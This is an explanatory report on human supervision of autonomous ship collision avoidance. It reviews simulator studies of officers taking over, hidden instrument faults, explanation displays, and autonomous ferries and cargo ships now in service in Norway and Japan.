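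Konishi and colleagues are concerned that officers on automated ships will have less experience than their predecessors. Their results suggest that such officers could still avoid a collision by giving themselves more time, provided they recognise when they don't understand the situation. The students in Storfjorden who caused close-quarters situations did not realise that they didn't understand. But the two groups faced different tasks. In the Japanese scenario the display had been hidden, so everyone knew they had missed what came before. The Norwegian students had a plan in front of them, which could make the situation look clearer than it was.

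Using the whiteboard leaves out the walk to the bridge and the first moments after waking, both part of the three minutes that master mariners estimated for an emergency call. Participants also do not have to decide whether to take over, because they already have control, so the experiment measures what they do once in control.

### Faults that nobody announced

In the grounding of Royal Majesty, the officers never received an effective warning. A simulator experiment in north-east England created a similar situation. Chan, Pazouki and Norman, in *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers & Their Trust*, asked 50 cadets and officers to keep a bridge watch alone on a bulk carrier at 14 knots. Each participant did three 20-minute exercises while filling in a quiz, a worksheet and a logbook, which stood in for the paperwork of an ordinary watch. One exercise contained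 only routine fire-alarm tests, while the other two contained a fault.

After 11 minutes of the rudder exercise, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees to starboard by itself, and the indicator showing the ship's rate of turn froze. The heading display and the radar still worked and showed the turn. After 9 minutes of the gyrocompass exercise, the compass began to drift by 3 degrees a minute. The autopilot followed the false reading, so the ship turned while its heading display stayed at 000. The turn was still detectable because the magnetic compass clicked as the ship turned, the clouds moved across the windows, the other ships were no longer where they should have been, and a second gyrocompass showed the true heading. In both exercises, an alarm sounded when the ship was about 20 degrees off course.

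| | Rudder fault | Gyrocompass fault |
|---|---|---|
| Main heading display | Showed the turn | Showed a steady course |
| Alarm sounded after | 236 seconds | 414 seconds |
| Reacted before the alarm | 52% | 16% |
| Reacted after the alarm | 38% | 14% |
| Never reacted | 10% | 70% |

When the alarm sounded in the rudder exercise, 24 people had not yet reacted, and 19 of them then did. In the gyrocompass exercise, 42 people had not yet reacted, and only 7 did so after the alarm. They had less time left, about four minutes instead of five, but this hardly explains so large a gap. A more likely explanation is that the heading display confirmed the rudder alarm but contradicted the gyrocompass alarm, and most people seem to have believed the display.

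When the alarm sounded in the gyrocompass exercise, the ship was only about a quarter of a mile off its track, which would be harmless in open water but serious in a channel. Chan and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to complacency or bias towards automation, and suggest that participants may have neglected routine checks such as comparing the compasses. Few participants used the independent evidence, but the exercise cannot show what they were thinking.

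Only 7 of the 14 qualified officers reacted to the gyrocompass fault, compared with 5 of the 14 cadets in the final phase of their training and 3 of the 22 other cadets. All the officers noticed the rudder fault.

The team also analysed a group of 28 people (14 officers and 14 final-phase cadets), 12 of whom noticed the gyrocompass fault. They are almost certainly the same people as the corresponding groups among the 50, because the numbers match exactly, including the fastest reaction of 213 seconds. The analysis therefore adds detail about them but does not replicate the result.

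Among the participants who completed more than half of the paperwork, only one noticed the fault, and only after the alarm. Most of the group turned to the paperwork once they had safely passed an oncoming ship, and from then on only glanced at the radar. The order of the exercises may also have mattered. Nine of the 12 who noticed the fault had done the exercise with the fire-alarm tests first, which could have made them more alert. But participants chose their own order, so those who started with that exercise may have differed in other ways.

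The fastest participant had completed a course on navigation equipment a week before. Chan and colleagues treat this as support for wider use of the course, but one person's result is weak evidence. In the group of 28, 5 of the 14 people with additional training in automated systems noticed the fault, compared with 7 of the 14 without it. A later experiment with 60 people directly tested training for such faults.

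### False positions and a jammed rudder

Navigators in experiments at a British university faced a similar problem with the satellite position. The first participants were 75 final-year navigation cadets, followed by a group of serving navigators that included a marine pilot. Teams of five or six took a simulated 393-metre container ship through the traffic lanes off Land's End in fog. A simulated attack moved the ship's displayed position 300 metres east every two minutes.

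Cadets and younger navigators took eight minutes on average to notice the error, by which time the position was wrong by 1.2 kilometres. They then struggled to work out which way it had moved. The senior navigators noticed almost at once and needed 15 seconds to confirm the error and report it. They then plotted the ship's position by radar and set up parallel index lines, which show on the radar screen whether the ship is keeping its planned distance from a fixed point on land. Laying the radar picture over the electronic chart would have revealed the error.

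This false position moved at almost 5 knots, about ten times as fast as the error that built up on Royal Majesty. The senior navigators said they would have missed a slower drift, or one that began during a course change. Everyone had also answered questions about cyberattacks before the exercise, so they had reason to suspect the equipment. They worked in teams, so only one person had to notice the problem, an advantage that a backup officer working alone would not have.

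In a second exercise, the rudder jammed hard to port with the engine at full ahead as the ship entered the port of Valencia. The fault was obvious, and the teams detected it within seconds. But they hesitated for an average of 40 seconds before starting an emergency response, a quarter of the 2 minutes and 40 seconds before the ship struck the breakwater. The researchers had made the grounding unavoidable, so the exercise cannot show how many teams could have saved the ship. It does show a delay between noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do about it. The officers on Manawanui also knew almost immediately that the ship was not turning, but they took far longer to find out why.

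### Why the results do not carry over

These experiments all concern stepping in, but each gives the officer a different part of the job and does the rest for them.

| What happens | What the officer knows at the start | What the experiment measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with a proposed plan | A decision is needed, and what the system intends | Telling a good plan from a poor one | Noticing the danger unaided |
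| Sudden control | The ship is theirs, and they have missed what came before | Understanding the traffic and acting in time | Deciding whether to take over |
| Hidden fault | Nothing unusual | Doubting a normal-looking display | Judging a proposed manoeuvre |

Suppose a system gets into difficulty 100 times and warns the officer in 90 of them. If the officer responds correctly to 80% of the warnings and notices 30% of the problems that come without one, the officer deals with 72 + 3 = 75 of the 100. Responding correctly to 90% of warnings would add nine to that total, while noticing 60% of the unwarned problems would add only three, but in those cases nothing else protects the ship. If the system warned the officer only half the time, the same improvements would add 5 and 15 respectively. An experiment on warned officers therefore cannot show that a ship is safe without separate evidence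 on how often its system fails without warning.

The effect of having more time also differed across the three situations. The ferry operators did better with 60 seconds than with 20 because they needed time to deal with a critical event. In the gyrocompass exercise, 11 minutes were not enough for 70% of the participants, but extra time is of little use to someone who sees no reason to look. More time might have helped the students in Storfjorden to study a complicated plan, but several of them used less time than they had.

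The effect of experience at sea varied with the task. It made no significant difference with the ferries, helped with the gyrocompass and the false position, and made captains slower but more thorough in the Japanese emergency. Experience may help most when an officer has to know which instrument to doubt and what to check it against, and least when the task is a quick response on an unfamiliar screen. No experiment has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of task. The British comparison also included only a small number of senior navigators.

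The evidence on workload is more consistent. Operators did worse with three ferries than with one, the students found plans harder to read when several ships were involved, and almost all the people who got furthest through the quiz missed the compass fault. The ferry result is the strongest because the researchers assigned the number of vessels at random. The quiz result could partly reflect causation in the other direction, since anyone who noticed a fault would have stopped filling in the quiz.

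In several of the experiments, people's descriptions of themselves poorly predicted how they performed. The Norwegian students' ratings of their own understanding did not correspond to how good their judgement was. Before the false-position exercise, 82.5% of the British cadets said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, yet cadets then relied on a false position for about eight minutes. Trust questionnaires therefore cannot replace simulator experiments, although they are much cheaper.

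### What a simulator can and cannot show

The most reliable findings from these experiments are the large differences between people and between situations. The percentages depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers chose. If the Norwegian team had replaced its hardest encounter with another simple crossing, the students' average accuracy would probably have risen, even though they would have been no better at judging when to step in.

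The proportion of poor plans is also artificial. Half the proposals in Storfjorden were poor, but nobody would approve a navigation system that was wrong half the time. If one plan in a hundred were poor and an officer behaved like student 1, with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a specificity of 0.25, then in 1,000 warnings the officer would correct all 10 poor plans and override about 740 sound ones. Only one intervention in 75 would be necessary. Each needless intervention carries some risk, as the two close-quarters situations showed.

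After a few hundred good plans, student 1 would probably intervene less often and might begin to miss poor ones. Such overreliance builds up over months, but these exercises lasted minutes. Participants also knew they were in a test, so detection rates in service could be lower, even though officers there would know their equipment better.

A bridge simulator is closer to the job of a backup officer ashore than to that of one on board. It cannot reproduce the feel of a ship beginning to turn, which might alert an officer on board to a drifting compass. An operator ashore would not feel the turn either, and would be looking at screens much like those in the experiment, though they would know that the ship was real.

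## Experiments on showing officers what the system sees and why it acts

Transparency means showing the officer what the system has detected, how it interprets the situation and what it plans to do, while an explanation gives the reason it chose one manoeuvre over another. A better display could have given the Storfjorden students the look ahead they asked for, but not necessarily the reason the system chose its route over the one they had in mind.

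In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Mica Endsley, whose three-level model of situation awareness underlies much of this research, argues that transparency about the present and the near future helps situation awareness most. Explanations mainly concern what the system has already done, and they help people build a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves. A display that marks a crossing tanker as a danger helps the officer during the crossing. Learning afterwards why the ship slowed down instead of turning helps on later watches, because the officer then knows one of the principles the system works by.

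Zhang and colleagues treat explainable AI and automation transparency as the same thing, and some designers count the system's reasons as part of transparency. Because usage varies, it is safer to compare experiments by what the screen showed than by what the researchers called it.

### Three layers on a radar screen

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, designed a display that adds information in layers. They reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The display therefore starts with the decision, then adds the analysis behind it, and then the input data. The table applies these layers to the crossing with the tanker.

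| Layer | What it adds | In the crossing | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Planned track, next course and speed, whether the ship intends to give way | A 30° turn to starboard, marked as giving way | A turn across the tanker's bow |
| Analysis | Which targets matter, the type of encounter, where the ship has room to turn | The tanker in red, labelled as a crossing ship | The tanker labelled as a head-on encounter |
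| Input data | Every detected target, and the state of the sensors | A circle around the tanker's echo | An echo with no circle |

Officers can find something to criticise even in the decision layer. In the designers' example, the ship is about to meet another head-on and plans to turn 12 degrees to starboard. Many officers would want a larger turn, to make sure the other ship noticed it.

If the tanker is missing from the target list, however, the decision layer shows a straight track and the analysis layer shows no danger. Only the input layer could reveal the error, and the designers add it last. They reasonably avoided showing everything at once, since too much information could overload the supervisor. But an officer who calls up the input layer only when something looks wrong will not call it up in this case.

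To prepare an experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues had a navigator create 70 traffic situations, which two other navigators checked for realism. Two more navigators then looked at five situations with the layers added and described aloud how they thought the system would resolve the conflict, not how they would have resolved it themselves. In the situations, the ship was in conflict with only one other ship at a time, and there were no weather effects or technical failures.

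Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports the resulting experiment with 34 navigators. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. The workload result is encouraging because the designers had worried about overload, though an experiment with 34 people could have missed a small effect. If the experiment used only the kind of situation prepared for it, the data on the screen were correct throughout. The results would then show how well navigators follow a working system, but not whether the input layer helps them notice when the system has lost a target.

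### Seeing ahead, and doing less

*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Storfjorden team developed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations in response to its students' requests. The team tested the layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. To measure situation awareness, the researchers used a standard technique of stopping the simulation and asking participants about the traffic.

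Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, much as the first group of students had said they would. However, situation awareness did not improve evenly across its three levels, and participants tended to make decisions passively.

*Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), the slides for a talk given shortly before, listed better performance with the layers, better projection, and refraining from intervention when necessary. Refraining and passivity can be the same behaviour. An officer is right to leave a sound plan alone, but leaving a poor plan alone defeats the purpose of having a backup officer. A general reluctance to intervene would make officers leave both kinds of plan alone more often.

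An invented example shows how an average score could hide this. Suppose that 10 plans in 1,000 are poor, and that without the layers, officers catch 90% of the poor plans and leave 70% of the sound ones alone. With the layers, they catch 70% and leave 90% alone. The number of correct judgements rises from 702 to 898, but the number of poor plans that go ahead also rises, from one to three.

The preference for seeing ahead also calls for some caution, because a simulation of the next twenty minutes is only as good as the system's predictions. An officer who watches the tanker pass safely on the screen may be less ready to respond if the real one turns.

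### Telling people beforehand what the aid considers

Research outside shipping is more favourable to transparency. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that covered both normal operation and automation failures. Transparency had a large effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium effect on their speed. It also made people depend on the automation more.

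Pharmer and colleagues tested two forms of transparency in a simplified collision-avoidance task. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each saw 40 encounters online, 32 of which required a turn. Sixteen seconds into each encounter, a decision aid recommended a direction. The student then had eight seconds to choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side, but could not change speed. In four of the 32 encounters, the aid recommended the wrong direction.

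The aid gave each turn up to 1 penalty point each for coming close to the other ship, departing far from the original course, and breaking the collision rules. It recommended the direction with the lower total. The students learned the three factors before they began, but not the formula.

In an earlier experiment, the aid ignored the collision rules. Participants followed its advice 71% of the time, although it was right about 87% of the time. They followed 89% of its recommendations to turn right, but only 63% of those to turn left, which went against the rule they had been taught. When they rejected the advice to turn left, they ended up a good deal closer to the other ship. In the new experiment, participants followed the aid more and performed better.

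Pharmer and colleagues credit the new instructions, but the aid had also changed. It now gave weight to a rule participants already believed in, so they may have followed the aid more because they liked its advice better. A group that used the new aid without the new instructions would be needed to separate these explanations.

In a second experiment, showing half the participants the aid's confidence in each recommendation brought no benefit. This counts against relying on a certainty score such as the 98 in Porathe's proposed display, although the result may not apply to officers on a bridge because the participants were psychology students clicking on a simplified picture.

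Both experiments also found only a weak link between how much people trusted the aid and how often they followed it. Following the aid is also not the same as judging it well, because a student who accepted every recommendation to turn would have been right in 28 of the 32 encounters but wrong in the four where a person was needed.

### How a contrastive explanation works

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose and colleagues built this into their explanations for the planner that chooses among 52 manoeuvres. They call the result a contrastive explanation, and produce it as follows:

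1. The software takes the manoeuvre the planner has chosen.
2. It selects two alternatives. One is simply to stay on the planned route. The other is the cheapest candidate of a particular type, such as a port turn or a reduction in speed.
3. It compares the chosen manoeuvre with each alternative, one cost term at a time, and keeps only the terms on which the chosen one is better.
4. Of these, it picks the term with the largest difference.
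5. It translates that term into something a navigator would recognise and inserts it into a prepared sentence. A collision cost becomes a CPA, a rule cost becomes the number of the rule, and a deviation cost becomes a change of course or speed.

In symbols, the reason is the term f for which

f(alternative) − f(chosen)

is largest, provided that the difference is greater than zero. The method works only because the planner's total is a sum of separate terms.

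To give the officer time to read the explanation, the software simulates the traffic ahead in five-second steps and reruns the planner at each step. It generates the explanation when the planner first departs from the planned route in the simulation. The officer therefore sees it before the ship begins to turn, which makes it more forward-looking than most of the explanations Endsley has in mind.

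The next table applies the method to the crossing in which the container ship turns 30 degrees to starboard. The first three figures in each row show how much higher the alternative's costs are than those of the chosen turn, using the same illustrative costs as before. Jose and colleagues split the deviation cost into several parts, which the table combines.

| Alternative | Collision | Rule | Deviation | Reason given to the officer |
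|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | **+500** | +100 | −20 | CPA of 1.46 miles instead of 0 |
| 15° to port | +30 | **+100** | −10 | Obeys the rule for crossing ships |
| 30° to port | 0 | 0 | **+20** | Smaller penalty for changing course |
| Slow to 6 knots | 0 | 0 | **+30** | Keeps a speed of 12 knots instead of 6 |

The first two reasons are clear. The reason against holding course is distance, and the reason against a 15-degree port turn is the crossing rule, because the container ship would pass close ahead of the tanker.

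The 30-degree port turn is a more difficult case, and it is the alternative the officer would see, because the method picks the port turn with the lowest penalty. The planner rejects it only because turning to port carries a higher penalty. Since both turns are 30 degrees, giving the size of the course change would not help the officer understand the choice. Most officers would probably assume that the planner was avoiding the tanker's bow, and the explanation would not correct them.

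Another weakness is that the method keeps only the terms on which the chosen manoeuvre is better, so its explanations always favour the plan. In the last row, slowing down would give a CPA of 1.79 miles, more than the chosen turn would, but the explanation mentions only the speed. A backup officer is looking for faults in the plan, so a sentence that also gave the strongest point in favour of the alternative would be more useful, though the officer would have more text to read in the same time.

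If the tanker is missing from the target list, the planner keeps to its route, so the software generates no explanation for the officer to question, even though questioning the system would be most useful then.

### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters on a map that showed the proposed route, the planned route and one alternative. The explanations and a table of nearby vessels appeared beside the map. After each video, the participant accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre.

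| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships crossing, one to give way to and one that should give way | 3 | 1 |

(The order of the first two encounters does not affect the result, since all four participants accepted both plans.)

The three who declined the plan for two head-on ships wanted to talk to the other vessels and then carry out a manoeuvre that broke one of the collision rules. They may have understood why the planner chose its route and still preferred to agree a solution by radio, which the planner could not do, so the explanation did not obviously fail. But seeing the alternative made it easier for one participant to accept the plan.

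The study had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the three or the one judged better. Jose and colleagues were collecting opinions on the explanations, not measuring performance. Participants could pause and rewind the videos, although the researchers reminded them that real encounters are urgent.

On scales from 0 to 10, the participants rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and for understanding its reasoning. They also liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to accept or decline a plan, possibly because the display lacked the electronic chart, radar plotting and camera views that navigators are used to.

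The ratings also suggested that the explanations increased workload. This is an impression rather than a measurement, because it came from a question about how the explanations affected the ability to react quickly. The effect appeared to depend on the encounter. One participant hardly looked at the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved, which would fit the trouble the Storfjorden students had with plans involving several ships.

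Jose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty. The study also had no group that saw the same encounters without explanations. The simulated system knew the exact position of every vessel, the other ships kept straight courses, and there were no shoals, so all the explanations rested on correct data. The simulated ship was an 8-metre boat that could turn quickly, and one participant suggested that explanations would be more useful on large, sluggish ships, where the choice of manoeuvre has greater consequences.

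### Explaining a controller that has learned

A neural network that outputs a rudder command produces no list of penalty scores to compare, so researchers have to infer the reasons for the command by changing the network's inputs and observing its outputs, or by building a simpler model of the network.

Feature importance is a score for how much each input affects the output. If moving the tanker one mile changes the rudder command by 10 degrees, and a change in the wind changes it by 1 degree, the tanker's distance gets the higher score. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed seafarers mock-ups with scores of this kind for speed and rudder. Most seafarers found the scores easy to understand, but seeing them rarely changed what they intended to do.

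Such scores can mislead when inputs depend on one another. The tanker's range, bearing, course and speed together determine its closest point of approach. If the network receives all five and a researcher changes only the range, the inputs describe an encounter that could not exist at sea, and the network's response may reveal little about how it handles real ones. The officer also can't tell from a high score for the tanker whether the ship is turning to obey a rule or simply to get out of the way.

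The other approach replaces the network with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. Engineers run the learned controller through many simulated situations, record its commands, and fit a readable model to them. Jose and colleagues cite Gjærum and colleagues (2021), who used linear model trees to explain a program that had learned to dock a ship. Such a tree sorts situations by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the quay is less than 50 metres away. Each branch ends in a simple formula for the command, which shows which way each input pushes the rudder.

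The surrogate explains the controller's decisions only to the extent that it imitates the controller. Even if it comes within one degree of the controller's rudder command in 98 situations out of 100, the other two may be the crowded encounters in which an officer most wants an explanation. In those encounters, the surrogate would give a clear, sensible reason for a command that the controller issued on some other basis.

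An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the command, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An officer can judge only plausibility. Most officers would accept that the ship is turning to starboard because the tanker has right of way, even if the network had learned to turn to starboard for anything ahead because that was usually rewarded in training. Such a network would make the same turn when the danger lay to starboard.

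Engineers can test an explanation in a simulator by removing the supposed reason. If a ship supposedly turned because of a tanker but still turns when the tanker is removed, the explanation was wrong. They would have to repeat the test after every update. According to 2019 slides on the National Academies website, learning systems may change daily, weekly or monthly, so training people once is not enough. Likewise, a surrogate built for last month's controller may not describe the current one.

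Readable planners can also give false explanations. If programmers had attached the crossing rule to every rejected port turn, the sentence about the 30-degree turn would have been false but would have sounded more natural than the true one. Engineers can catch such an error only if they check the planner's costs, but being able to check them is a considerable advantage over a network.

### Asking the system a question

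Three of the four participants in the study by Jose and colleagues wanted to choose the alternative themselves. They also asked for alternatives with other passing distances and times. One saw no need for alternatives that reduced speed, because navigators rarely slow down to avoid another ship.

One way to meet these wishes would be to let the officer ask questions in ordinary language. Jose and colleagues propose such conversational interfaces for future work and cite research by Hodne and colleagues on their use with autonomous ships. The contrastive method already provides much of what is needed. If the officer asks "Why not slow down?", the software can restrict the search to candidates with a lower speed, find the one with the lowest cost, compare its cost with that of the chosen option and report the difference. A language model would only have to turn the question into a restriction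 and the result into a sentence.

Letting the language model do more than that is dangerous. It could easily write a fluent paragraph about good seamanship without using the costs, and the officer could not tell. Showing the figures beside the answer would at least let the officer check it.

Talking to the system also takes time. A question and a spoken answer might take 30 seconds, in which a ship at 18 knots travels 0.15 miles. That distance is small in open water, but 30 seconds is half of the minute that the earlier time budget allows for deciding. Talking to the system also competes with using the radio, which three of the four participants would have wanted to do in the hardest encounter.

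Questions about what the system has detected may be more useful than questions about its reasons. If an officer asks "Which ships are you avoiding?" and the answer omits a tanker the officer knows is nearby, the officer has found a fault that an explanation of the planner's preferences would not have revealed. Tests of a conversational interface should therefore include encounters in which the system has missed something, and record whether officers ask what it has detected.

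### When to explain

Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations may work best on demand. In a simple crossing, the planned track on the map usually makes the reason obvious, and a text box only gives the officer more to read. Their participants also disagreed about when explanations should appear, which supports letting each officer choose.

The objection to explanations on request is that people ask for them when something puzzles them, and a poor plan may look ordinary. The Storfjorden students who wrongly believed they understood the traffic would have had no reason to press a button marked "Why?". An officer who has come to rely on the system after months of good plans is even less likely to press it.

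Drawing on a review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues propose a framework for adaptive transparency, in which the system estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. Researchers in the reviewed studies have estimated such states from brain activity and other measures. An overloaded operator might see only the proposed turn and the main danger, while one with time to spare would see more. A wrong estimate could hide information from an officer who needs it. Adaptive transparency would also make the display less predictable, since the same encounter might look different on two nights.

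A simpler arrangement would always show the planned track and the list of detected ships, and give reasons when the officer asks for them. The system could also show a reason unprompted in a few cases that engineers define in advance, such as when two manoeuvres score almost the same or when the planner is about to break its usual pattern. The permanent display would help officers notice ships the system has failed to detect, which explanations can't do. Testing whether officers would keep looking at it after several hundred uneventful crossings would take a much longer experiment than any of these.

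### From liking an explanation to acting on it

The studies of ships' officers have mostly measured what people prefer, how useful they find the information and how well they follow the traffic. These measures are reasonable while a design is still changing, but high usefulness ratings, like the Storfjorden students' feeling of understanding, do not show how often people intervene correctly.

An experiment to settle whether explanations improve officers' judgement would have them face the same encounters with and without explanations, in real time and with no chance to rewind. Some of the system's plans would be sound, some would be poor because of the planner's settings, and some would be poor because the system had lost a target. The researchers would count missed and needless interventions separately, so that they did not mistake a change in officers' willingness to intervene for better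 judgement.

Testing whether explanations improve officers' judgements would require many more people than most of these studies had. The four mariners who tried the contrastive explanations, for example, made 16 decisions in all. If explanations raised the share of correct judgements from 70% to 80%, researchers comparing two groups would need about 290 decisions from each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. At eight encounters per officer, this means at least 36 officers in each group, and probably more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

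## Ships in service and what officers say about the role

Ships in daily service could eventually provide data on far more decisions than any experiment. A ferry that crosses a fjord several times a day meets real traffic while an officer watches, and a log of each time the officer stepped in would be more useful than another 56 simulator runs. As of late 2026, the closest candidates are a handful of coastal vessels in Norway and Japan, all of which still have a crew on board, according to the latest public accounts.

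### Norway: two on the bridge and an engineer ashore

Marit and Therese are battery-electric cargo ferries that carry groceries across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for ASKO, a Norwegian food wholesaler. Marine Link reported that the original plan was to sail with about four people on board, including captains, and then with nobody after a two-year trial. In mid-2026, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, Marit still had two people on board while awaiting final approval. These two can take control if necessary.

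Yara Birkeland carries containers of fertiliser 11 nautical miles from a factory quay to the port of Brevik, a trip of about an hour. In an account written around 2024, its owner, Yara, said the ship had a crew of three. It could leave the quay, sail to Brevik and dock by itself while the navigator watched, and the crew then moored it by hand. But testing had not yet begun on the part of the system meant to detect other ships and decide how to respond, so the navigator was presumably still judging the traffic. Yara expected the trial to be close to complete by early 2026, about a year later than first planned.

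One person ashore now supervises all three ships, but that person is not a navigator. Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg and the shipping company Wilhelmsen, runs the control centre in Horten and has so far moved only the engineer's job there. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* lists approval for one ship in July 2025, two ships per operator in October, and a trial with three in February 2026. Kongsberg explained that the engineer's job was the easiest to move because a chief engineer already spends much of the time monitoring automated systems. According to SINTEF, the navigator's job will move next, then the captain's. Kongsberg adds that the centre can also steer a ship remotely if necessary.

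The centre's experience so far is therefore in monitoring machinery on three ships, and it doesn't show whether one person could take over a crossing on one ship while looking after the other two. Kenneth Vestly, the technician on the first three-ship shift, told Workboat365 that good tools helped, but that talking with the crews on board made the job work. The companies want to bring those crews ashore next, which would leave later technicians with nobody on the bridge to talk to.

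SEAMLESS, a European research project with 26 partners, has worked on displays for that stage. In normal operation, the screens show only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew ashore and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes responsibility for some of them. SINTEF reports that the partners demonstrated managing several vessels in the Oslofjord in late May 2026.

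Passing a ship to a second crew avoids splitting one crew's attention. The second crew doesn't have to walk to the bridge, but it hasn't been following the ship and needs time to receive the handover. The first crew also has to notice that it can't cope and say so while already busy with another ship. A demonstration with the partners present is unlikely to have tested that step hard.

### Japan: "Level 4" with a crew always on board

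The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes the four MEGURI2040 ships as operating at Level 4. The term comes from the scale for cars and means full autonomy in a designated area, under certain conditions, without human intervention. For now, however, seafarers are always on board, where they handle the radio and watch for lights and shapes, according to a note to *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), the Japanese transport ministry's (MLIT) announcement of the first certificate.

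Shapes are the black balls, cones and other signals that ships hoist by day. Like the lights ships show at night, they can indicate that a vessel is fishing or cannot manoeuvre freely, and an ordinary power-driven ship must keep clear of both. If the tanker in the running example came from port instead of starboard, the container ship would normally be the stand-on ship. But if the tanker showed red, white and red lights in a vertical line, meaning its ability to manoeuvre was restricted, the container ship would have to give way. An officer who misses the lights could therefore leave the planner working with the wrong rule. On these ships, people continuously interpret part of the input, not only after an alarm.

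The passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto received that first certificate on 5 December 2025, for the route between Shin-Okayama and Tonosho in the Seto Inland Sea. Its system detects other ships, plans a route around them and moves the rudder. According to Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry*, three manufacturers each developed collision-avoidance software and compared results to refine it, aiming to come close to the quality of a human crew. *自動運航船技術を活用した内航海運の課題解決* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that the ferry has also berthed automatically at Tonosho, a narrow and very difficult port.

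For a demonstration that month, a mobile centre on the quay analysed the weather and monitored the ferry's equipment for abnormalities, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026). These functions support a crew rather than replace it. A permanent centre offers more, including help with navigation and engine operation, and the project has tested support for several ships at the same time.

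The other three ships carry cargo. The container ship Genbu, built for autonomous operation, calls at ports between Kobe and Tokyo. Mikage, a smaller container ship of a type common in Japan, sails between Kobe and Nagoya and passed its inspection on 25 March 2026. Hokuren Maru No. 2 carries lorries of milk and farm produce between Kushiro and Hitachi, a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres. Fog and fishing fleets make this the hardest of these routes for a system that has to spot small boats.

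Of the four ships, only Genbu has a published crew size, eight or nine people. Sakurai (櫻井), in *船上の減員体制を想定した機関室火災対応訓練*, describes an engine-room fire drill on the ship that tested whether six could manage. The crew aimed to be ready to flood the engine room with carbon dioxide within about ten minutes. Sakurai cautions that the results apply only to the conditions of the drill. A fire could also damage sensors or power supplies, so an officer might have to take over the navigation, but in a crew of six that officer may already have a job in the fire party.

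| Ship | On board | Ashore | What the system does alone | Public figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marit and Therese | Two on the bridge (Therese in February 2026, Marit in mid-2026) | One engineer for three ships | Intended for the whole crossing | No takeover count |
| Yara Birkeland | Three in about 2024, with two planned | The same engineer | Leaves the quay, crosses, docks | 175 voyages by about 2024 |
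| Olympia Dream Seto | Crew at all times | Support with weather and equipment | Detects traffic, plans, steers, berths | No takeover count |
| Genbu | Eight or nine | Engine monitoring and navigation support | Navigates under set conditions | No takeover count |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Crew, number not public | Support centre | Navigates under set conditions | 96% "operational rate" in first tests |
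| Mikage | Crew, number not public | Support centre | Navigates under set conditions | No takeover count |

### Many crossings, few figures on interventions

The 96% figure is the closest available measure of time under autonomous control. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports it as the system's average operational rate "in the sea area" during tests that began in October 2023, but doesn't define it. If it refers to distance, people steered for about 32 kilometres of an 800-kilometre passage. That could have been one planned stretch among fishing boats or thirty short, unexpected interventions. A backup officer would find the planned stretch easy but the unexpected interventions exhausting. The developers also improved the system in 2025, after the rate was measured, so the current rate may be higher.

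The Norwegian ship Yara Birkeland had completed 175 voyages by about 2024, but Yara doesn't say on how many of them the system steered throughout. On another Norwegian route, Flakk–Rørvik, Kongsberg counts more than 20,000 fully automated ferry crossings, according to Ship Technology. That is a lot of experience with automatic crossing and docking. However, if "fully automated" means that nobody intervened, the total leaves out the crossings on which the captain took over, and we can't calculate a takeover rate without knowing how many there were.

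Even a perfect record must be long to show that takeovers are rarely needed. If a ship completes n voyages without needing a takeover, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. For 175 voyages, this is one in 58. A ship that needed a takeover once in every 1,000 voyages would have an 84% chance of completing 175 without one. With 20,000 crossings, the limit falls to about one in 6,700, though only for that route and that kind of traffic.

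The Japanese trials may produce better data. A draft list in MLIT's *MEGURIの４隻の実証運航で検証する事項* includes the ship's position and speed, the traffic, the weather, whether the navigation equipment was working, how the crew responded to alarms, and what work they were doing. The ministry would combine these data with the observations of the people on watch. An analyst could use such a log to count how often officers took over and see what the traffic was like each time. It would be harder to tell which takeovers were necessary, because someone would have to judge what would have happened otherwise, as the experts did for the Storfjorden scenarios.

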